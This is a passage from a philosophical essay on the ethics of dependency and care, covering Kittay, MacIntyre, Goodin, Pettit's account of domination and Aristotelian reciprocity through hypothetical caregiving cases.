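Rawls's choosers, who don't know who they will be, have to take the thought seriously, but even they may leave Joseph out. Wolf (2023), in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, points out that Rawls, like the more recent philosopher Asha Bhandary, frames the choice with David Hume's conditions of justice, which excludes people who need lifelong care. Hume thought justice arises among people who have roughly equal power and need one another's cooperation. Joseph can't cooperate and Vera has no need to, so on Hume's view justice doesn't hold between them. He did allow that humanity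 would require us to treat much weaker creatures gently.

### Some mother's child

Kittay needs an argument that covers her daughter Sesha, whom Rawls's theory leaves out. In *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, she approaches it through a small incident at Sesha's group home. Staff were wheeling Sesha, wrapped in a towel, from the bathroom to her bedroom through a corridor where male residents and staff might pass. The director thought this an affront to her dignity and had a more private room made ready. Sesha may not have minded, and may have no sense of shame about such things, so Kittay wanted to know what dignity the director was protecting.

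The usual philosophical answers don't fit. Kant bases dignity on the power to govern oneself by reason, which Sesha may not have. Martha Nussbaum offers a more generous list of human capabilities, including play, the senses and ties to other people. But it also includes practical reasoning and political life, and Nussbaum calls a life like Sesha's tragic because some of these are out of reach. Kittay rejects that description. She suspects that any standard of human functioning will shut somebody out, so she looks for the source of dignity in relationships. Her argument runs roughly like this:

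1. Everyone who survives infancy does so because somebody took responsibility for their care.
2. That carer has worth, and her devotion gives worth to the person she cares for.
3. Damaging that person therefore also wrongs the carer.
4. So each of us has an equal claim to the treatment due to some mother's child.

A "mother" here is anyone, man or woman, who treats a dependent person's well-being as bound up with their own. Kittay illustrates this with the image of Mary grieving over Christ, in which we see his suffering through hers.

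This reason works better with Vera than most of MacIntyre's do. Vera has no mother, but Joseph's mother spent thirty years keeping him alive. Leaving him to starve on the day she died would undo her work.

Harming Joseph is different from walking past him, though. Kittay could close this gap by adding that we wrong a carer if we let her work go to waste when we could easily save it. That seems right in Joseph's case, but only because Joseph himself matters. Collins imagines a boy who wraps a rock in a blanket and asks people to be quiet while it sleeps. She thinks the boy really cares for the rock, though his care has less moral value than it would if the rock had interests. If the boy died, nobody would have to take over caring for the rock, because a carer's devotion creates a claim on others only when the one cared for has a life that can go well or badly.

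Kittay writes both that only a being with value of its own is worth a mother's efforts and that those efforts confer the value. Her solution is that caring relationships "at once confer and acknowledge" worth. But if the mother acknowledged worth that was already there, Vera can acknowledge it too, and the mother is no longer essential to the argument. If the mother created that worth, it is hard to see what made the newborn Joseph worth her efforts.

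The hardest case is an abandoned baby. Kittay says that the baby has dignity if anyone would have been willing to care for it, including a mother who would have kept it in better circumstances. But if nobody in the community would have taken it in, Kittay accepts that the baby did not yet have equal dignity, though it may have shared in the dignity of the human species. If Vera found this baby on a hillside, most people would think she ought to pick it up, and that the absence of anyone else makes her duty stronger. A defender could say that Vera's own willingness would supply the missing relationship. But then an unwilling Vera would owe the baby nothing, and her duty shouldn't depend on whether she is willing.

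*Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) objects that Kittay's chain of obligations, from the dependent person to the carer and from the carer to society, treats the ties of care as private and prior to politics. It proposes starting instead from the disabled person's citizenship. Joseph would then have a claim in his own right, whoever his mother was. But citizenship creates duties among citizens, so it would not give Vera, who isn't a citizen, the same claim.

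### Need and the power to meet it

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political theorist Robert Goodin had suggested a simpler basis. He argues that vulnerability is the source of our duties to children, friends and clients, even though these duties seem to come from blood, affection or contract. If a person's interests depend on what I do, I have a special responsibility to protect them, and the more they depend on me, the stronger that responsibility is. Kittay herself takes Goodin's model as the moral foundation of care, as 吳 (2005) notes in *依靠與平等*, a Taiwanese study of *Love's Labor*. She can therefore rely on that model where the argument about mothers fails.

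By Goodin's principle, Joseph's mother had a greater duty to him than the neighbours did because he depended on her more. This explanation doesn't assume that motherhood itself creates a special duty. This morning he depends on Vera, since nobody else knows he is alone. If a neighbour turned up with a key, Vera's responsibility would shrink.

But people can make themselves vulnerable on purpose. A suitor might tell Vera that he will starve himself unless she marries him. His life would then depend on her choice as much as Joseph's does, but she clearly doesn't have to marry him.

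Collins's "dependency principle", from her 2015 book *The Core of Care Ethics*, helps with this. It says that you have a responsibility to fulfil an interest when three things are true:

1. The interest is important and unfulfilled.
2. You are capable of fulfilling it.
3. Doing so would not be too costly.

Marrying the suitor would require a great sacrifice from Vera, and he can feed himself, whereas feeding Joseph would take her an hour. None of the principle's conditions depends on whether the carer was ever a child, might fall ill or lives in the same town, so the principle passes the test without revision.

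Care ethicists tend to distrust principles, and it would be odd for Vera to check a list of conditions before helping. Collins answers this objection by separating how people decide from what justifies the decision. Someone who sees a toddler drowning in a shallow pond should pull the child out without stopping to reason about it, though the reasons that make this right can be abstract.

The clause about cost causes more difficulty, because Joseph will need care every day. At 50 hours a week for forty years, his care would take 104,000 hours. That would be ruinous for most passers-by, so they would owe him a meal, a telephone call and perhaps some help later. Vera never tires or falls ill, so the same work would burden her less and she would owe him more. She wouldn't owe him everything, since she may have plans of her own, and Collins's wording doesn't specify how much of them she would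 have to give up.

The principle also doesn't determine who should help when many people could. If three hundred neighbours can each easily feed Joseph, all of them have a responsibility to him, but he may still go hungry. Goodin answers that people in this position share a duty to organise. The neighbours need a rota, and a neighbour who does nothing to help set one up has failed Joseph even if his own turn would never have come.

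A sceptic can still ask why another person's need should give anyone a reason to help. Goodin and Collins have no deeper fact to offer someone who is unmoved by that need. But the other arguments also rest on premises they can't support further. MacIntyre's argument from past care assumes that people should pass on what they have received, and a sceptic can question that just as easily. It seems more certain that Joseph's hunger matters than that care received from one person creates a debt to another.

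### Where Kittay and MacIntyre part

MacIntyre could accept most of this. Misericordia already responds to urgent need, whoever has it, so he could set his four reasons aside and say that Vera should go in because Joseph is in distress. The difficulty is in his account of why misericordia is a virtue. In *Dependent Rational Animals* he says that we need such virtues "in order to flourish", and that people can acquire and exercise them only within relationships of giving and receiving. Vera flourishes without any such relationships. MacIntyre can say that Joseph needs help, but his theory doesn't explain why ignoring him would be a defect in her.

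A human right to care would bind Vera, since people are supposed to have human rights against everyone. MacIntyre rejects such rights and compares believing in them to believing in witches and unicorns, because every attempt to justify them has failed. Shrader-Frechette replies that failure to prove something doesn't disprove it. In 1900, for example, nobody could have given good reasons for believing in neutrinos. Her paper also sets out what MacIntyre dislikes about the modern idea of rights, including that they attach to individuals as individuals and not as members of a particular community. Joseph's claim would need that feature to bind someone from outside the community.

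Anna Bachiochi's 2025 thesis, *Understanding Dependency in the Work of Eva Feder Kittay and Alasdair MacIntyre*, finds that both philosophers want people to care without calculating, think the return can come through the community, and give feelings a part in acting well. They disagree about liberalism, so Kittay would treat Joseph's care as a matter of justice for the state to secure, while MacIntyre would treat it as part of the common good. MacIntyre calls the flourishing of the very young, the old, the sick and the disabled "an important index" of how the whole community is doing, so a town that let Joseph starve would be failing as a town even if everyone else ate well.

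The two views may be closer in practice than this suggests. In an interview about *Disability, dependency, and care*, Kittay said she had never thought of the state as the only source of doulia, and that the state should stay well away from caring relationships. But Vera is not Joseph's fellow citizen or neighbour, so neither the liberal state nor the common good gives her a reason to help.

Bachiochi also argues that Kittay and MacIntyre each risk self-contradiction by adding a concern for care to a theory that doesn't usually contain one. Vera finds a similar tension in both. Kittay wants equality for everyone but bases it on the partial love of particular carers. MacIntyre wants people to give without asking what they will get, but he explains why such giving is a virtue by appealing to what human beings need to live well.

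MacIntyre treats dependence as a feature of the kind of animal each of us is, while care ethicists often treat it as a relation. *What Does It Mean to Depend on Someone* (Blog of the APA, 2024), for instance, describes utter dependency as a relation between dependency workers and people who would come to harm or die without their attention. Bachiochi thinks care ethics would lose this relational view of people if philosophers turned it into a branch of virtue ethics. The view matters in practice because, as Kittay observes, dependent people need a lasting relationship with a carer as well as the care, since who provides it often matters as much as what they do.

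Joseph's situation this morning is a problem for a purely relational view, because his relationship with his mother ended when she died, but he is as dependent as he was yesterday. Collins avoids this problem by holding that relationships matter for the sake of the people in them, as food and shelter do, and that we have a reason to begin a new relationship when it would be valuable to someone. On this account, the claim is Joseph's own, and it includes a claim to have somebody who will come back tomorrow.

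### A reason without a memory

Noddings's argument applies least well to Vera, because ethical caring draws on memories of care and Vera has none. She might have some after a week of feeding Joseph, but those memories can't motivate her to come on the first morning.

Noddings's account is more convincing as an explanation of how people become able to care. *Caring animals and the ways we wrong them* makes the related claim that social animals in general need to receive care to become able to give it. It also treats care as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. If both claims are true, Vera could have a duty to feed Joseph even if she felt no pull towards him.

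That would make her care poorer, though perhaps not useless, since Joseph would still get his lunch. Collins compares a devoted son who keeps up his old father's house with Wanda, a social worker who does the same job mainly for the pay. The son's help is worth more to the old man, but Wanda is caring for him too. Collins also thinks people can often bring themselves to care by attending to someone's suffering, or by acting as if they cared until they do. Nobody knows whether this would work on someone who had never been a child.

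## What are the dangers of depending on someone more powerful?

Suppose Vera goes in, feeds Joseph and comes back every day. Joseph will not starve now, but his life depends on someone who needs nothing from him, and nobody else knows what she does in the house. The writers discussed so far mostly ask why people should give such care, but many disabled people who have lived under other people's care ask what it lets the carer do to them.

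### Dependence that institutions create

The British sociologist Mike Oliver thought that modern societies produce much of the dependence they claim to relieve. In *Social Policy and Disability*, Oliver (1988) accepts that disabled people need help. He says that everyone in an industrial society relies on others, so disabled people differ only in degree, and he asks why they are so much more dependent.

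Oliver attributes disabled people's dependence partly to the way work is organized. Factories demanded a speed and discipline that excluded many people who had managed under slower methods, and workhouses and asylums took them in. In Oliver's day, the British government paid for equipment to make individual disabled workers more productive, but Ford couldn't claim a grant for making its assembly line usable by everybody. Oliver also notes that the royal family would count as economically dependent by the definition commonly applied to disabled people, yet only its fiercest critics call it dependent.

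Services add to the problem because helpers come to assist with dressing, meals and the toilet only at restricted times, and their employers and unions limit what they may do. If the last visit of the day is at seven, a woman who can't undress alone has to go to bed at seven, even if she isn't tired. Special schools took children out of lessons for physiotherapy, and surgeons operated when it suited the hospital, so Oliver isn't surprised that many pupils came to think of themselves as ill. Even useless gifts could be hard to refuse. Lord Snowdon designed a wheelchair that nobody with paralysis could use, but disabled people who turned down such generosity seemed to confirm that they were resentful.

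Oliver says professionals call people independent when they can wash, dress and cook without assistance. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, instead defined independence as "being able to make independent decisions". By her definition, a man whose assistant buttons his shirt in a minute so he gets to work on time may be more independent than one who spends an hour buttoning his own.

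Oliver argues from British examples and doesn't measure how much dependence institutions create. No reform would have made Kittay's daughter Sesha self-supporting. But his examples show that needing help is different from lacking control over it, and that services can reduce a person's need for help while also reducing her control over the help she gets.

In *Reconciling Equality to Difference*, the philosopher Anita Silvers (1995) argues against care ethics that replacing equality with caring or trust repeats the repression of people who are already on the margins. For a person who relies on somebody's caring, "submissiveness remains the price of good treatment", because they have to look suitably helpless and stay on good terms with the helper, whereas a person with an equal right to help can demand it.

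If Silvers is right, MacIntyre's virtues of receiving look more suspect. A woman who is courteous to a graceless helper may be showing good character, or she may be making sure that the helper comes back. Her courtesy would look the same in both cases, so it would help to know whether she could be rude without risking the help she needs.

### Four paradigm cases

Silvers wants disabled people to escape dependence, while Kittay wants everyone to embrace the kinds that people need. A 2021 paper in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* suggests that such writers often use "dependence" to mean different things. Each generalises from a typical dependent person, whom the paper calls a "paradigm case", borrowing Kittay's phrase. The paper finds four such cases in the literature.

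Noddings, Ruddick and Held often start from the infant. This makes it obvious that everyone has been dependent, that there is no disgrace in it and that somebody must respond. But healthy babies grow up, so these writers can easily overlook people whose dependence lasts and who outlive their parents. Hardly anyone objects to a parent's authority over a baby, which makes unequal power look harmless. And because most parents want to comfort a crying baby, starting from the infant can obscure what many dependent adults know, that need doesn't always lead to care.

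Oliver and Silvers have in mind a physically disabled person who could run her own life if other people stopped getting in the way. They notice how helpers take over and what it feels like to have no say. They have less to offer people who will never run their own lives, and they seldom ask how the helpers fare. Treating dependence as an injustice to abolish may also add to the shame of people who remain dependent.

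Kittay's paradigm case is a person with a profound intellectual disability, like Sesha, who will need help with everything all her life. Because a willing carer may not always be available, society has to organise care and support carers. Focusing on such cases can obscure the dependent person's own power. The political theorist Stacy Simplican describes autistic people whose aggression injures their carers. These people are extremely vulnerable but sometimes dangerous, so they aren't purely helpless.

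The paper takes its last case, the refugee, from the philosopher Judith Butler. Refugees' survival depends on governments, laws and people they will never meet. Butler can therefore explain why some groups are much more exposed than others, and why dependence can make people angry enough to resist. She is also suspicious of care itself, which she thinks can become an instrument of aggression. This suspicion gives little guidance to someone who needs another person to feed them today and has to tell good care from bad.

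In 1997 Jenny Morris, a British writer on disability, wrote that people could not have both care and empowerment. She changed her mind after meeting a different kind of dependent person during a research project. She visited a young man at the residential school where he had lived since he was four. His parents, teachers and care staff all said he had no way of indicating yes or no. Later she saw him at a day centre, taking an active part in relationships with the staff and other young people. Someone there had started from the belief that he had a right to communicate and had looked for a way to make it possible.

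By 2001 Morris was arguing that people should challenge the ways society creates dependence without denying bodily needs. The young man's story supports both points. The school had left him more helpless than he had to be, as Oliver would expect, but he could not have changed this without a carer who made an effort to help him.

The *Hypatia* paper adds that philosophers may choose their cases to suit conclusions they already hold. This explains much of the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Ruth, who moved in with her daughter Anna after a stroke, fits none of the four cases neatly, because she can make decisions but can't get out of the bath without help. Silvers and Kittay could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she should rely on Anna's affection or on a right she can enforce.

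### The charge of "slave morality"

Some feminists had already accused care ethics of making a virtue of subordination. Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, used the term "slave morality" for oppressed people's tendency to praise the traits their position forces on them, such as meekness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill Puka, Claudia Card and Victoria Davion brought this charge against care ethics in the early 1990s. Women had done most of the caring, and had often lost much of their income and independence by doing it. Praising them for it without asking who cares for whom, and on what terms, may encourage them to continue. The "different voice" that Gilligan heard might even have come from women who had learned to mistake self-sacrifice for maturity.

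Kittay acknowledges that disabled people can similarly ask why a group struggling out of a subordinate position should adopt a morality that comes from that position.

She replies that subordinate people may have noticed something valuable that their superiors missed. If they abandon that insight when they gain power, they are likely to copy the people who used to give them orders. Heumann called independence a process of the mind, and Kittay asks about the people who do the "body things", the washing, dressing and toileting. An assistant who serves only as the instrument of another person's control becomes powerless, as that person used to be.

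This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses care ethics because of where it came from, since servants can discover truths. It works less well against the worry that praising carers keeps them subordinate. To answer that worry, Kittay needs the public support she calls doulia, which would let carers refuse bad terms.

Heumann could also reply that a disabled employer can pay her assistant properly, speak to him politely and respect his hours without either of them feeling any affection. Kittay hopes that affection will turn unpleasant intimate tasks into occasions for trust, and sometimes it does. But many adults would rather be washed by a courteous stranger than by someone whose feelings they have to consider.

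### Mothers, children and other adults

The usual example of care is a mother with her child. Hoagland objected that people are supposed to outgrow this relationship. Disabled adults have a more pressing objection, because strangers often treat them as children, and a moral theory modelled on caring for children seems to justify this.

Kittay answers that adults aren't always equals either. A sick person, for example, knows far less than her surgeon. Kittay argues that if people regard autonomy as the norm for every relationship, they will see paternalism as the only alternative whenever autonomy fails. She would prefer cooperative, respectful and attentive relations between the stronger and the weaker.

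Her answer establishes that people need some morality for unequal relationships, but not that mothers and children provide the right one. A mother may decide what her two-year-old eats because he has no considered view about it. The surgeon's patient has had sixty years to form her views, and she keeps the right to refuse the operation even if refusing is foolish. Grace Clement, another philosopher of care, comes closer to what the patient needs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that good carers foster the autonomy of the people they look after and keep some of their own.

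Kittay's boldest reply is to question the ideal of independence. She accepts that unjust institutions create much unnecessary and stultifying dependence, but writes that "if dependency is constructed, independence is still more constructed". She points to a passage in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 about the billions of dollars that discrimination costs the country through "dependency and nonproductivity". In her view, part of the law's case for independence is that it saves money.

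She also quotes the comedian Richard Pryor, who had multiple sclerosis and could no longer cross a room without help. Pryor told an astonished interviewer that the disease was the best thing that had ever happened to him, because he had never trusted anyone before and now he had to. But Pryor was rich and famous and could presumably choose his helpers. Someone who has to trust whoever the agency sends may not be so glad of it.

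Still, Kittay is right that everyone needs other people. A man who drives himself to work needs road builders, mechanics and oil workers. He feels independent because he depends on so many different people that hardly any of them could stop him on their own. If one garage treats him badly, he can go to another. Ruth needs far fewer people, and one of them could keep her at home all day.

### Three ways it can go wrong

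Someone who depends so heavily on another person may suffer neglect or abuse, paternalism, or domination. These dangers often occur together, but Ruth could suffer any one of them without the others.

Neglect and abuse are the most familiar dangers. Anna, who has slept four hours a night for a month, hears Ruth call, turns over and leaves her in a wet bed until morning. That is neglect. Slapping Ruth for calling would be abuse. Carers can neglect people they love, without any ill will, because they are exhausted or don't know how to care for them. This is one reason why helping carers also protects the people they care for.

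Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Suppose Ruth wants to walk to the shop alone. Anna has read about falls, so she hides Ruth's shoes and says they are being repaired. Ruth is clean, well fed and safe, but she has lost control over her afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* describes a larger-scale example: societies have often put people with certain disabilities into segregated institutions because others thought them incapable of making decisions. Oliver quotes the disabled sociologist Irving Zola, who wrote that respect for people's integrity must include letting them take risks.

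Some interference of this kind may be justified. If the stroke had left Ruth unable to understand what traffic is, Anna might be right to keep her from going out alone. Ruth could also ask Anna to interfere. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Thomas Simpson (2017), a political philosopher at Oxford, imagines a man trying to drink less who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. The friend restricts his choice, but on his own terms. It would be different if she kept the key because she had decided by herself that drink was bad for him. Ruth could make a similar arrangement by telling Anna to hide her shoes after dark, and Anna would then be carrying out Ruth's decision.

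Domination is harder to see because it can exist even when nobody interferes. Imagine that Anna never neglects or overrules Ruth, who walks to the shop whenever she likes. But Anna owns the house, holds Ruth's bank card and keeps the only telephone upstairs, and nobody visits. Anna could stop the walks tomorrow. Anna dominates Ruth because she has unchecked power to interfere, even though she doesn't use it.

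### The kindly master

This idea of domination comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Philip Pettit. He told Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free* that the Romans liked to imagine a slave whose master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does almost anything he wants, but the Romans still thought him unfree because he did it only with his master's permission.

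In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that one person dominates another in a choice if he can interfere with it more or less at will and knows that he can, whether or not she knows it. He interferes by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving her about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The complaint becomes serious when his power extends to what Pettit calls basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, seeing other people and moving house. Ruth needs Anna for all three.

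Carers have a kind of power that this list of interferences doesn't obviously cover. Anna could keep Ruth at home without locking a door, by not helping her down the steps. Failing to help someone doesn't usually count as interfering with her. But if Anna lets it be known that she helps only people who are pleasant to her, she has put a penalty on complaining. Anyone who applies Pettit's theory to care should therefore count control over essential help as a power to interfere, or they will overlook most of the power that carers have.

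Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about the kind of power Anna has over her mother, Ruth. The first is that Anna might interfere, which is less likely the better her character is. The second is that Anna decides whether to interfere, which remains true however kind she is and even if she never does. Simpson quotes Pettit's summary, from an earlier book, that freedom "requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others".

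The power can also do harm when no one uses it. In *Disability and Domination*, O'Shea applies the republican idea to people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities, who often live under extensive legal and institutional power. He argues that people can live in fearful uncertainty and become servile just because others could interfere with them arbitrarily. Ruth may laugh at jokes she doesn't find funny and say nothing about the cold tea. Pettit's test for adequate protection is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

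Dependence is not itself a form of domination, because Ruth could need just as much help from a daughter who had no way to take advantage of her. Care ethicists can accept Pettit's complaint about unchecked power and still deny that there is anything wrong with needing people.

### Can good character remove the power?

Pettit's answer is no, but good character matters more in a rival theory. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people's real objection is to being someone's inferior, which he calls subordination. As Pettit explains the theory, superior power creates subordination only if the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker person submits to it. So a stronger person might end the subordination by refusing to use or welcome her advantage.

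Pettit tests this on Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over Nora. Pettit thinks Nora would need a different law even if Torvald wished her nothing but good and perhaps regretted his legal position. Those attitudes would be enough if subordination were her only problem. Pettit seems right, because Torvald's regret could fade and Nora would then have no remedy.

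Kolodny counts gratitude as a form of submission when the weaker person is grateful that the stronger one uses her power kindly or doesn't use it. This is a useful warning, and it is compatible with MacIntyre's praise of gratitude because people can be grateful for different things. Ruth may well thank Anna for making soup, but something is wrong in their relationship if she finds herself thanking Anna for letting her keep her shoes.

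A good person can give power away as well as refrain from using it. Mounk recalls that John Stuart Mill wanted to renounce the rights English law gave him over his wife, but could not legally do so. Pettit told Mounk that when he began teaching in America he was shocked by his power over students' grades, so he promised to refer any complaint to an independent examiner. Anna could give Ruth her bank card and a telephone, and give a neighbour a key to the house. These steps reduce Anna's domination of Ruth to the extent that Anna can't reverse them when she is annoyed. If Anna can take the card back at any time, Ruth still depends on her good nature.

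Simpson argues that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. He imagines a slave with three masters, where no master can interfere alone but any two can do so together. If one is hostile, the slave is safe only if both of the others refuse to join him. Even if all three are kind, Simpson thinks the slave still depends on their goodwill, since two of them could change their minds. He also describes a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well that upper-caste people also use. Every villager has come to reject caste, and the Dalit no longer thinks about the danger, but only the villagers' convictions stop them from attacking him. If convictions never count as protection, he is not free, and neither is anyone else whose neighbors could join together to attack them.

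Pettit replies that a crowd that might one day combine is not yet an agent with power over anybody. It would become one only if its members knew that the others would back them. This reply is convincing for strangers in a street, but less reassuring for Ruth if Anna, Tom and the visiting nurse already meet in the kitchen to discuss what to do about her.

Pettit and Simpson can both be right about what Ruth needs. Anna has power over Ruth even if Anna's character is good, so Ruth needs outside protection. But other people have to provide that protection, and it will fail if none of them cares what happens to her. Spreading the power among several people helps because Ruth no longer depends entirely on one person's character.

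### Listening to the person who receives care

Care ethicists usually look for protection inside the relationship. Noddings tells the carer to watch how the cared-for responds, and Tronto includes alertness to abuse in her account of responsiveness. Kittay says that provisions count as care only if they suit the person and she can take them up. A carer who took this seriously would notice that Ruth had stopped asking for her shoes. This protection requires no law or official, and it works even when nobody else is there.

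It also leaves the carer to judge her own conduct by evidence that her power may have distorted. If Silvers is right about what dependent people must do to be treated well, those most afraid of losing their carer will try to look contented.

The difficulty is greater with people who can't describe what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Disability* reports an argument by Silvers and the philosopher Leslie Francis that nobody forms an idea of a good life alone. Most people work it out by talking to friends and relatives. Silvers and Francis suggest that a person with a cognitive disability can do something similar with others who know her well, and that the result deserves equal respect. They add that someone who can't announce a decision may still show trust or withdraw it. If Joseph relaxes with one helper and goes rigid when another comes in,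 he has shown them something about whom he trusts. The second helper may prefer not to understand this, so it matters that somebody else is present.

### More than one voice

The political theorist Laura Back worries that when the main carer is the only link between a disabled person and the public, nobody else hears from the disabled person. This is an argument for having several people speak for a dependent person. Back wants those who interpret such a person's interests to draw on as many sources of insight as they can. MacIntyre's proxy, an old friend who knows what the person would have said, could be one of them.

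Consulting more people is not enough to prevent mistakes about a dependent person. Parents, teachers and staff all agreed that the young man in Morris's study could not communicate, and they were wrong. They had known him in the same places and had probably learned from one another what to expect of him. A useful second opinion would come from someone who met him elsewhere and did not need the others' approval.

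Several spokespeople can do a lot without any power over the carer. If a neighbour tells Anna that Ruth misses her walks, Anna may agree. If Anna disagrees and won't listen, someone needs the authority to decide between them.

Republicans tend to rely on people's power to object. In *A Life of One's Own*, De Wispelaere and Casassas propose that disabled citizens should have rights to take part in social life, to contribute to the community and to contest political decisions. The first two rights also protect people, because someone who does things with others has people who will notice if she disappears. The right to contest suits Ruth, who can write an angry letter. But in *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, O'Shea doubts that a democracy based on contestation suits disability justice. A right to object helps Joseph only as far as other people are willing to use it for him.

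### Support, inspection and the law

Support for carers prevents some neglect. If Anna had one free night a week, she would be less likely to ignore Ruth's call. Someone could pay for that night without having any authority over Anna.

Inspection, by contrast, can protect Ruth from serious abuse only if someone has more power than Anna. An official who can only visit by invitation and offer advice leaves Anna's power as it was. Someone must be able to enter the house against Anna's wishes, find Ruth another home and take Anna to court. Laws that forbid a carer to take a disabled person's money or hold her against her will also depend on someone stronger than the carer, since the carer has to obey them even when she would rather not.

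Oliver wanted three changes to make professionals answer to disabled people:

- a law against discrimination, which would let people enforce their claim to services
- access to records, including the contents of "locked medical cabinets"
- public money for organisations that disabled people run themselves

He thought each would fail without the others. The law alone would enrich lawyers, professionals would find ways to mystify people who had only the records, and the organisations would have little political force without basic rights. He did not expect higher spending by itself to help, because it could pay for more of the services that had taken control away. He did not trust privatisation either, because charities had run homes and special schools almost since the welfare state began, and he thought they created dependence in the same way.

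### A way to leave

The last protection is the ability to go somewhere else. In the interview with Mounk, Pettit says that American employers can push workers around because being out of a job is so hard on them. In his paper, he mentions divorce and strikes as ways the law lets people protect themselves. Kolodny also thinks that unequal power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it.

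A dependent person usually can't escape dependence, but she may be able to depend on someone else instead. Ruth needs money of her own, another home with a free room and someone to drive her there to do this. If she has all three, Anna has a reason to treat her well, even if Ruth never leaves. O'Shea sees merit in a universal basic income, which would give Ruth the money but wouldn't provide a room or a driver.

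Disabled people who employ their own assistants can dismiss a bad one. Oliver remarks that professionals depend on disabled people for their salaries. This gives an individual client little power while an agency pays the wages, but much more once she pays them herself. The assistant may then need protection from her, which is Kittay's worry about people who provide bodily care. Ordinary employment law can provide some protection, such as a minimum wage and a fair procedure before dismissal.

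Ruth can leave without help from anyone stronger than her carer, as long as the carer doesn't block the way. If the carer hides the telephone or refuses to hand over the bank card, Ruth needs the police. Joseph could never leave by himself. Somebody would have to decide that he should go and then take him, so his leaving depends on the same outsiders as inspection does.

These outsiders then have power over both the carer and the person she looks after. The asylums and special schools that Oliver describes belonged to such a system of official protection. Pettit thinks people have worried about the danger from the state for at least as long as they have worried about the danger from private masters. A still stronger guardian placed above the state would only pose the same danger. His solution is for citizens to control the state together, in a way that protects each of them. According to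 Simpson, Pettit expects this to work because citizens vote, protest, disobey and in the last resort rebel, and a government that expects resistance is reluctant to provoke it.

On this view, many weaker people who can act together keep the strongest party in check. Ruth can take part by voting or joining an organisation of disabled people. Joseph can't take part, so he is safe only if some of the others remember to include him.

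## What does friendship based on reciprocity ask of unequal partners?

Joseph can only hope that other people remember him. Someone with something to offer in return is in a stronger position, because anyone who forgets her loses what she offers. Friendship based on reciprocity builds on this advantage. This ideal is much older than care ethics, and Aristotle, who gave the classic account of it, thought that unequal partners could have such a friendship too.

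### Aristotle's rule of proportion

In Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friends must wish each other well and each must know of the other's goodwill. A man can't be friends with wine, because he may hope that it keeps, but only so that he can drink it, and it can't wish him well in return. Two people who admire each other from a distance aren't yet friends if neither knows of the other's admiration. Each must also love something in the other, whether usefulness, pleasant company or good character.

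Unequal people can meet these conditions. A chapter of the same book, *Of friendship between unequal persons and its rule of proportion*, discusses pairs such as father and son or ruler and subject. They do different things for each other and shouldn't expect the same things back. The better or more useful person should receive more love than he gives, and Aristotle thinks this proportion creates "a sort of equality" between them. He doubts that friendship can survive an enormous gap, such as the one between people and gods, though he says nobody can fix the exact limit.

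Near the end of Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes how unequal friends quarrel. The stronger thinks he should get more because he puts more in, as he would in a business partnership. The weaker wonders what use a powerful friend is if he never helps. Aristotle agrees that each should get more than the other, but of different things. The needy friend should get more help and the stronger one more honour. Some benefits, such as those we receive from parents and gods, are too great for any honour to match, and then friendship requires only what a person can do.

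Help and honour are hard to weigh against each other. *Nicomachean Ethics Book 9*, in H. Rackham's 1934 translation, explains that a shoemaker and a weaver can use money to compare shoes with cloth, but friends can't use it to compare what they give each other. Aristotle tells of a man who promised a harpist more pay the better he played. The next morning the man refused to pay anything, because he had already given the harpist the pleasure of looking forward to the money. This was no return, because a return has to be something the other person wants, and the harpist wanted the money.

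### Equal, proportional and passed-on returns

When two parents each mind the other's children for one evening, each gives as much as they receive. Equal exchange suits people with similar resources, and either parent can easily tell if the other has fallen behind.

Friendship based on reciprocity would suit Nadia and Walter badly. Nadia is a lawyer who earns $200,000 a year. Walter, who taught her at school, is 78, can't drive and lives on $16,000. Every Thursday she takes him to the hospital, and last winter she paid $1,000 towards his heating. He reads drafts of her speeches and tells her when they are dull.

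The American philosopher Lawrence Becker (1986) argues in *Reciprocity* that returning good for good is a basic virtue, and that a fitting return depends on a person's means. Nadia's $1,000 was half a per cent of her income. Returning the same amount would cost Walter a sixteenth of his income, while returning the same share would cost him $80. Even $80 may be too much, because a poor man misses each dollar more than a rich woman does. An hour spent on her speech may be the best return he can make.

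In *What Is Reciprocity?*, Schmidtz (2012) condenses Becker's idea into a principle that begins "When you can", so someone who has nothing to give doesn't break it. But the principle also gives him no claim to anything, because it concerns how people should respond to favours they have already received.

A person can also reciprocate by passing a benefit on to someone else. Suppose a woman needs six units of donated blood after giving birth. She never learns who the donors were, so over the next few years she donates six units for strangers. Becker extends reciprocity in a similar way to explain what people owe to future generations. Passing a benefit on lets people reciprocate even when the giver needs nothing, though the original giver doesn't benefit from it.

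In an encyclopedia article also called *Reciprocity*, Becker reports a dispute over whether people owe a return for every good they receive or only for those they invite. He says most philosophers find the principle unproblematic only when the whole exchange is voluntary. The dispute matters more to the weaker friend. Walter asked for the lifts but not the heating money. If uninvited gifts create debts, Nadia can put him in her debt whenever she likes, and he can hardly do the same to her.

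### What the weaker friend gains

Walter is an expense to Nadia, but his comments also contribute to her life. He can call a speech dull without wondering whether it is safe to annoy her, because she wants honest criticism from him. Ruth may not have this standing with Anna, so she might laugh at jokes she doesn't find funny.

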